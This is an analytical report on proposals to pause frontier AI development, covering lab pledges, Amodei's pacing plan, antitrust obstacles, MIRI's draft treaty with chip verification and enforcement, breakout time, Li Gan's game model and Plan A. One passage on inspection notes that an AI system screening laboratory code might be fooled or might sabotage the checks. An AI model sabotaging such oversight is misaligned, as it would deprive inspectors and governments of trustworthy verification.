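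The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. That is a good objection to an American slowdown but a weaker one to the letter, whose signatories expected this problem and therefore asked for an international effort. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The tools would still have to work on Chinese laboratories, and the signatories did not explain how.

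Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants development stopped, objected that the letter's wording let ordinary readers think of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face while signatories thought of something far worse. TheZvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. A company can learn little from such an ambiguous letter about whether its rivals would really stop.

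### A pledge for researchers

In May 2026, a proposal appeared for researchers to act without their employers. They would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their colleagues across the frontier laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, made the same pledge. Once the threshold was reached, they could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory, using code letters instead of company names.

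The chief executives' promises leave open who would stop first. Under this mechanism nobody has to, because a researcher gives up nothing until the count reaches the threshold, and everyone can see how close it is. Crowdfunding works in a similar way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its goal.

However, the website would count only pledges, so on the day of the walkout each researcher would have to risk a job without knowing how many others would do the same. Those on the main American work visa would have 60 days to find another sponsor if they were dismissed. About one in ten Anthropic employees signed a letter that required almost no sacrifice, which suggests that far fewer would join a walkout. A reader of the proposal estimated that the less trusted laboratories were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would fail unless people at companies such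 as xAI joined it.

Researchers may also be losing their leverage, because a strike will disrupt laboratories less as AI takes over more of the researchers' work. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The proposal's author was looking for someone else to run the scheme.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. First, each laboratory would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian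 states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Admitting outside evaluators comes closest to supplying assurance. If evaluators work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, each company can learn from someone other than its rival whether the rival is keeping an agreement. Anthropic moved first, without conditions, and within hours Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This is the expected pattern in an assurance game, although companies give up far less by admitting evaluators than by stopping a training run.

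The evaluators have to be believable, and critics have found reasons to doubt them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, the evaluation group that Amodei favours, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties would give OpenAI grounds to discount a report favourable to Anthropic, though they don't show that the report would be false. TheZvi wrote in December that evaluators were not getting the full employee-like access that the two companies had promised, because the companies had trade secrets to protect.

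The replies from other leaders were friendly and mostly vague. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A company that keeps training but delays its releases is still racing, so Musk's version would give Anthropic no reason to slow its own research. Hassabis also expressed support. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

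Trump's remark amounts to a very high payoff for racing alone, as in the first table. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* makes this point with a more detailed model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which allows one side to be ahead. One outcome, "Trust", matches the second table: both sides prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the side that is behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei assumes that China would sprint, because he wants to keep advanced chips from China while the United States slows down. In the model, the side that is behind stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. On this view, evidence that convinced Beijing of the danger would do more to bring about a joint pause than export controls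 would.

Other critics think the plan mainly serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls it a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The suspicion is reasonable for audits, which small companies can afford less easily than large ones. It is less plausible for limits on the rate of progress, which would bind the leading companies first. But a company that makes a conditional promise is always asking for its competitors to be held to the same rule, so the demand alone can't show whether its motive is safety or profit.

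It is also unclear whether Amodei would want a joint pause. His plan for China has four levels of cooperation, ending in a full pause, yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) again rejects a pause. If everyone stopped, he would no longer have to fear that authoritarian states would get ahead, but he could still oppose a pause because of AI's benefits and his confidence that it can be built safely. TheZvi asked him to state plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, neither table describes his preferences, because both assume that each side ranks a joint pause first or second.

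### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for laboratories in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), before any of these promises were made. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and other developers would be told and would stop work on similar models. The first developer would then investigate and add safeguards, and work would resume when the models met a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead has since compared their risks under American antitrust law.

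| Version | Who checks that developers have paused | What a cheat risks | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Bad publicity | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | A contractual penalty | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that works with all of them | Damages for breach of contract | The auditor | Intermediate |
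| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator | Largely absent |

Under voluntary pausing, developers only say that they are willing to pause. Under the other three versions, someone checks whether they comply and cheaters face a penalty, but a developer could still decide that the lead it would gain was worth the penalty. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest tying penalties to revenue. They consider the mutual auditor the most promising compromise for the near term and would eventually prefer a law.

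Developers could also abuse the trigger. A company that is behind might welcome a failed test because it could use the pause to catch up, and a company that is ahead might falsely report danger to hold back its competitors. A single trusted auditor makes both kinds of abuse harder, though companies may hesitate to let one organisation shut down their main business on a judgement call.

### The antitrust problem

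In a letter of 4 September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). The laboratories' lawyers might well have advised against it on antitrust grounds. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A joint pause is an agreement between competitors not to develop or release products, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the justification.

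Felstead points out that the commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties that make a pause work also help prove an illegal agreement. A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promise vague and unilateral, but rivals can then rely on the promise less.

A court might not accept safety as a defence for an agreement to pause. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI may be different because the possible harm is so large and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. Few companies would want to test that in court, since private plaintiffs can claim triple damages and state prosecutors can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight,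 existing exemptions in American law only partly protect such agreements. European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A waiver would permit an agreement, but a laboratory that refused to join could keep developing AI. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The statute would also bind American companies that never promised anything, which matters when one holdout can make the pause fail, but it would not bind Chinese laboratories.

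## Enforcing a halt

A worldwide halt needs an agreement between governments, with ways to detect and punish breaches. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025 and revised in 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist, and they call many of its numbers guesses. But the draft is specific enough for a reader to trace how the agreement would work, from signing to a violation.

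### What the parties would sign

The United States and China would found the coalition. By the paper's estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two countries would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections, and either founder could veto its decisions. Other countries would join later. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

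Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Companies could keep running models that existed before the agreement, but could train them further only up to 10²³ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that its code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would cover a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous.

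Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals have that many, and a cluster that size would need about two years to complete a training run of the banned size. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, under monitoring, while smaller clusters would move to shared sites. Members would have 120 days to find, register and gather the chips. That deadline looks optimistic, since finding the smallest clusters would take two years, according to the draft's appendix. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the agreement could not normally buy them.

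Because better methods would weaken the limits on computation, members would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, or that improves AI chips. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing such research. Work on medical diagnosis and other specific applications could continue. The agreement has no end date, though the founders could lift the limits once they judged development safe.

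### Finding the chips and checking their use

An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see its power lines. Sixteen chips need about 11 kilowatts, so power readings won't reveal a small cluster. The appendix therefore rates each check by cluster size. The ratings below are for one country checking another.

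| Check | What it can establish | The authors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip counts | How many chips a buyer received and whether they are where the owner declared them | Very useful at every size down to 16 chips |
| Inspection of a site | Whether it contains a data centre, and how large | Very useful down to 100 chips, somewhat useful at 16 |
| Power use | Where a large data centre may be | Very useful from 10,000 chips, no use at 1,000 or fewer |
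| Whistleblowers | That a hidden site, training run or research project exists | Very useful at every size down to 16 chips |
| Interviews | Whether the accounts of staff and suppliers match the declarations | Somewhat useful at every size, mainly as spot checks |

These ratings are judgements, because nobody has tried the system. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) was confident about finding large data centres but unsure whether inspectors could find the smaller ones.

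Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could finish a banned run in about 1.2 days, or 4% of a 30-day month. To rule out such a run, the operator of a site that size would have to account for more than 96% of its chips' time each month. At a site ten times larger, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6%.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this accounting could work. The operator declares every job, and inspectors rerun a sample elsewhere to check the records. The inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish one kind of work from another if a determined state tried to mislead inspectors. They are more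 hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips that answer users' questions exchange much less data than chips used for training, so slow connections would hamper training and leave ordinary use almost unaffected.

Chips that report securely on their own work could eventually replace much of this, but MIRI expects them to take two to five years to develop. Until then, if the technical body can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This would be expensive for the owner, but it needs no new technology.

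Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even soon, if they gave one another enough physical access. Most of the methods the two reviewed still needed years of development.

### Checking ideas

Checking that nobody is doing forbidden research is harder, and in his talk Scher called this one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, but leaves open which research to forbid. It cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

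Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Inspectors could review the code of every large run on monitored chips and look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. A new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. The review would keep the results of such research out of the largest data centres, though it would not find the original experiments.

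Inspectors could also watch the people who can advance frontier AI, who Scher estimates number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Auditors could work full time inside the laboratories, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Employees from several departments could sign statements that no forbidden work was under way, which would cost little but would not stop a competent cheat. Scher also includes lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that the tests work for screening staff.

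Governments could immediately use whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. An AI system that screens a laboratory's code for violations would need more preparation, because inspectors would have to know that nobody could fool it and that it was not sabotaging the checks.

Watching researchers will also matter less as AI systems take over research, because a secret project would then need chips but few experts. This is why Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. MIRI's draft lets existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that they could contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so that assumption needs rechecking before anyone signs. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

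### Penalties inside one country

The agreement would leave each member to punish its own companies and researchers. Members would have to pass laws with penalties strong enough to deter violations, but the draft sets no fines or sentences. Scher thinks the penalties could include prison. He estimates that criminalisation would cut the total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

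No American, European or Chinese law in force in 2026 forbids a training run because of its size. Existing penalties apply to related conduct.

| Penalty | In force in 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of permission | The EU can order a model off its market. China can suspend public AI services. The US can withdraw a company's export privileges. | The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend one company's AI development. |
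| Fines | The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation of its transparency and reporting rules. | Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties tied to revenue for breaking a coordinated pause. |
| Liability | People who suffer harm can sue under ordinary law, and families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. | A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems. |
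| Criminal law | Deliberate breaches of American export controls, including chip smuggling, carry up to 20 years in prison. | The Sanders-Casar bill would allow up to 20 years for reckless breaches of certain provisions. |

Take again the hypothetical laboratory with revenue of $40 billion, which would lose $8 billion by stopping alone. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.0025% of its revenue. The European maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is still much less than the cost of stopping. If *q* is the probability that the authorities catch the company, *F* is the fine and *G* is what it gains by continuing, then the fine deters it only when

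*q* × *F* > *G*.

If the chance of detection were 50%, the fine would have to exceed $16 billion, or 40% of revenue. Few legislatures would approve such a fine, and a company might still take the risk if it expected superintelligence to make it far richer.

Withdrawing permission works better than fines, because a company that loses access to its chips can't pay to keep going. Criminal penalties apply to the executives who make the decision, and a bonus can't restore years spent in prison. Liability is the weakest of the four against an extinction risk, since nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, though lawsuits over smaller harms may make a developer more careful.

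Rewards for informants can raise *q*. The American securities regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, an informant could receive $120 million to $360 million from a fine of $1.2 billion. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers and their families protection and asylum but no payment, partly because a reward could look like paying citizens to betray their own country.

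### When a state breaks the agreement

If one member suspects another of running a secret project, it notifies the suspect, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A complainant that isn't satisfied can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and the suspect must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's order. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

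These steps could work against a small country. But the council needs consensus both to order an inspection and to take action, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision. China and the United States could therefore each block an inspection at home. The draft also allows an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because a member has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection. Scher notes, however, that no country has yet used this procedure. The only penalties left against either country are those that another state can impose by itself.

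Under Article XII, a member may act, including by force, against any state or group inside or outside the agreement on "credible evidence" that it is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the limits, or is about to. The basis is the right of self-defence, which, according to the article, "may require pre-emptive actions". Possible measures listed include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development", the seizure of chip clusters, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

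Force must be "necessary and proportionate" and a last resort. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. The attacker needs no prior approval, though the council reviews the action and can penalise misuse.

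The threshold for using force is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That would include a run slightly above 10²⁴ operations, which is smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. Bombing a data centre over such a run would hardly be proportionate, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether it was.

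A country leaving the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Article XII after it leaves.

### Can anyone punish a great power?

Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for the use of force: the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so a government might reasonably doubt that anyone would order one.

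That doubt weakens the deterrent. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a guaranteed penalty only had to exceed 1. If a party thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone will impose it, the penalty has to exceed 4.

One reply is that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat, because an out-of-control superintelligence would kill their own people too. On this view, the threat of force is needed for governments that wrongly expect to benefit. But those governments are also the most likely to fight back, so the reply is weakest for the governments the threat is meant to deter.

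Penalties would be more believable if they did less harm to the country imposing them. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each founding country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, and keeping important AI infrastructure in third countries. A rival could also use either one in an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran handled the veto differently. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. One permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, and Iran's friends could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. An AI agreement could similarly require both founders to approve chip deliveries regularly, so that either could stop them by withholding consent if it became suspicious.

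### Secrets and concentrated power

Inspectors who can recognise a forbidden training run may also learn how a laboratory trains its models or what an army uses its computers for. MIRI's draft would let them examine code and data under supervision, but would require a log of their access and forbid them to remove storage devices. Sensitive sites would get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher suggests that an automated reviewer could report only whether it had found a violation, without passing on the code. These measures would reduce leaks but not prevent them all, and Scher and colleagues accept that special treatment for some sites could look unfair. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly withheld full access even from evaluators they invited, so they would probably resist Chinese government inspectors more strongly.

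The agreement would also give two governments a lot of power. They could amend it without the other members' consent, and their inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of superintelligence. This reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but sceptics will see new surveillance introduced to prevent something that may not happen. Some safeguards would help whether or not superintelligence comes soon. For example, Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches, which would take at least that decision away from the two governments.

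### Breakout time

Even a believable penalty is useless if it comes too late. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, a proposal for an AI pause borrowed another idea from the Iran deal, whose negotiators had tried to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and kept only a small stock of low-enriched uranium, which lengthened its estimated breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

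Applied to AI, this means choosing the limits by how long a capable team would need to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones. If *B* is that breakout time and *D* is the time the other parties take to detect the breach, the response window is

*B* − *D*.

If the other parties detect a breach 5 months into a breakout time of 12 months, they have 7 months to negotiate, impose sanctions or do something more drastic. But if the true breakout time is 4 months, the breach succeeds before anyone detects it.

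The proposal aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years because estimates for AI are very uncertain. It argues that it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one and get four months. It counts a system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. It also predicts that progress will speed up near the danger point, since each model helps to build the next, so a slightly higher limit could greatly shorten the breakout time.

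He estimates that, at the current pace, AI will be able to fully improve itself in one or two years. To lengthen the breakout time, he would destroy the trained parameters of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, limit the number of chips any one organisation can hold, or do both. But anyone can download models that he estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders, and no government could recall them. Destroying the leading models would therefore add at most six to eight months, bringing the breakout time to roughly 18 to 32 months. Governments would also have to restrict chips and research to be confident of reaching even two years.

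A breakout limit is much harder to check for AI than for uranium. Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium, count the centrifuges and calculate how long it would take to enrich enough for a bomb. Nobody can measure how far a model is from being dangerous, and two competent teams' estimates could differ by years. Negotiators would have to agree on a forecast before they could agree on a limit, and revise both when somebody discovered a better training method. A longer breakout time also didn't protect the Iran deal from politics. The United States left it in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

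To gain more time, MIRI considered having members destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues decided instead to let monitored chips keep running, because existing AI is useful and they think inspection can work. As a result, a country that expelled the inspectors would still have its data centres, and the others might have little time to respond.

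## How long a halt can hold

If companies keep installing chips during a halt, breakout time (the time a cheater would need to build something dangerous) gets shorter even when everybody obeys. A laboratory that starts cheating in the third year has far more computing power than one that starts in the first month. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled this effect and calculated when two rival countries would stop finding a joint pause worthwhile.

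### A leader and a follower

In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Gan scores their best AI on a scale from 0, where it can do the engineering work of building AI systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The pause begins when the leader reaches 0. Each country uses its chips to serve customers, to make its models more capable and to do safety research, and during the pause it gives up only the work on capability. Its stock of chips, *K*, keeps growing:

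*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ exp(*gt*)

*K*₀ is the stock at the start of the pause, *t* is the number of months since then, and exp is the exponential function. Gan sets *g* at about 0.116, so the stock doubles every six months. Quadrupling the chips used for research only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles once a year.

Now suppose that the follower secretly resumes work. Its progress per month is

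*a* exp(*γt*) × *φ*(*F*) + *δ*(*L* − *F*)

where *L* is the leader's score and *F* is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a speed *a* and grows at the rate *γ* as the chips accumulate. The factor *φ*(*F*) represents the help that researchers get from their own AI, and rises from 1 at the bottom of the scale to 10 at the top. The second term is what the follower picks up from the leader's methods, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

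At the start of the pause, the gap is 0.058. The follower's own research closes it by 0.0014 a month and copying adds 0.0062, so copying supplies 81% of its progress. Copying slows as the gap narrows, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits until month 24 to cheat, the gap is still 0.058, but its own research is four times as fast, and it catches up in 5.74 months.

### When the agreement stops paying

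Gan measures the response window from when the cheating starts, so it includes the time needed to notice the cheating. In the main example, the leader can restart immediately, and the window is the time the follower needs to catch up.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2. If its rival notices in time and restarts, both are racing again and get 1.0. Inspectors catch a cheat at an average rate of *m* a month, which means that they catch it within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − exp(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

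3.2 exp(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − exp(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to *mw* ≥ 0.383. Inspection costs each country 27*m*. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and neither country will spend more than that on inspection, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. In a 36-month pause, it shrinks to that length in month 18.9. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to the countries paying for it.

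Gan then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
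| The follower has as many chips as the leader and relies on its own research | Never, even at the start |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the joint pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable to both sides. The calculation ends at month 31.8 because from then on the pause will expire before a side that cheats could catch up, not because the agreement breaks down.

The month 18.9 result depends too heavily on its inputs to be a basis for planning a treaty. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, and took the 12-month catch-up time from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. Other plausible inputs give very different dates. In the model's own simulation, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. When the payoffs include that risk, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before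 month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so the threat of a restart deters no one.

In the game, a country that cheated would also have a high chance of success. At the start of the pause, the least inspection that deters cheating would catch a cheat within 12 months only 32% of the time. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much inspection, which would cost each country 5.2 for a gain of 1.5. A government that fears extinction would probably want that stricter standard, but at that cost it could not have it for even a month.

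Being overtaken may also matter less than it does in the game. In the simulation, a follower that overtakes the waiting leader still loses the race to the top of the scale, because the leader restarts on schedule and does research much faster. A secret advance is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's computers.

### If chip production stops too

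The dates depend on chips doubling every six months throughout the pause. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change how much companies invest. In the calibration, a laboratory at full speed uses half its computing power to make models more capable, and it would have less reason to buy chips for that work during a pause. But it would still buy them to serve customers, so growth would probably slow rather than stop unless governments limited production.

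If growth in the follower's equation is set to zero, catching up takes about 15 months, whether the follower cheats in the first month or the fiftieth. With the payoffs unchanged, the catch-up time would never shrink to 6.89 months, and the agreement could hold for as long as both countries valued it. In this model, a limit on chip production therefore does more to sustain a long halt than cheaper inspection does.

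The equation leaves out better methods, which make a fixed stock of chips twice as useful every 7.6 months at the slower of the two rates used earlier for training caps. That is not much slower than the growth Gan assumed. A halt would slow the search for better methods, but a limit on chips would still need some limit on research for the window to last many years.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimated that heavy restrictions on chip supply would often gain 15 to 30 years on their own. The scenario's recommended course, Plan A, instead has the United States and China slow research into new methods while building many more chips under joint inspection. A co-author explains in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that methods leak to secret projects, while chips can be counted by inspectors and protected by guards. Spare chips also let developers choose less efficient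 but safer designs, such as models that reason in readable text.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* favours first banning new chip factories and data centres. Governments could lift that ban later if they found they needed more computing power for safety. If they built the data centres first and then found they could not control them, they would have to destroy enormously valuable equipment, which they would be very reluctant to do. This argument is convincing as long as nobody knows which approach is safer, though Forethought admits that its own approach would give secret projects more methods to steal.

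### Three limits on duration

Plan A would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s until around 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, gives three reasons not to plan on a much longer halt.

Alexander considers the collapse of the agreement the biggest risk. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, until the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran deal barely survived two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant rate, that would be a risk of about 7% a year, 19% over a 36-month pause and 75% over twenty years. Elections and crises would make the real risk vary from year to year.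 *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that countries might resume the race in worse political conditions than when they stopped.

Hidden chips are the second reason. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A's co-author estimates that a competent Chinese project would probably hide only about 0.5% of the world's computing power. But he still sees a roughly 20% chance that some secret project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the others to act.

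In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by early 2029. Even 0.5% of them would be a million, which could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about seven hours. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on dangerous AI needing far more computation than any training cap now under discussion, and on few new methods reaching the secret project.

The third reason, which also weakens training caps, is that better hardware and methods put dangerous training within more people's reach. Eventually, inspectors would have to find a few scattered machines anywhere in the world. Alexander thinks governments could slow this trend with little sacrifice, but might need authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown to stop it. He would therefore want the agreement to achieve its purpose within a few decades.

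A commenter on the scenario wanted limits on publishing research, as PauseAI and MIRI do, and wanted Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter objected that if both governments learned of a method efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and kept it from everyone else, each could run it secretly and neither could be sure the other was not doing so. Restricting publication would keep the method from many small groups but make it harder for the two governments to trust each other.

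Alexander adds that AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, a point the scenario's main text leaves out. A longer delay would therefore leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. He thinks this favours a halt of decades over one of centuries, so it is a weak objection to any halt that governments are likely to agree to.

### The overhang dispute

Critics of a pause also worry that chips and ideas would accumulate during it, and that this overhang could let companies make years of progress almost at once when it ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, gives the basic argument. When progress is gradual, developers can find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before building stronger ones. After a halt, companies would rush to use all the new hardware, and the next system might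 be far more powerful than anything researchers had studied.

The size of the overhang depends on the length of the halt. If chips double every six months, they double once during a six-month pause and increase 64-fold in three years. Critics first used the overhang argument against the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, though it is weakest against a pause that short.

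Forethought considers what would happen if Plan A collapsed. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without that growth would take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. These times depend heavily on the estimate. With the weaker relationship in Gan's model, where quadrupling the chips doubles the speed of research, the 2040 explosion would take three or four days, which is still too short for governments to do much.

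How much harm an overhang does depends on how dangerous AI would be without a halt. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one could not be much worse. But if the risk was 10% because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, building the chips during a halt and then losing control of them could make people much less safe. Many of the pause's strongest supporters hold something close to the first view, which partly explains why the objection has not persuaded them.

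A first reply is that without a halt, companies would have used the same chips for training as soon as they got them, and would have reached powerful AI earlier. A system built after the halt need not be more powerful than the one people would otherwise have had by that date. The harm comes from moving through the intermediate stages too quickly, so supporters need to slow progress through those stages.

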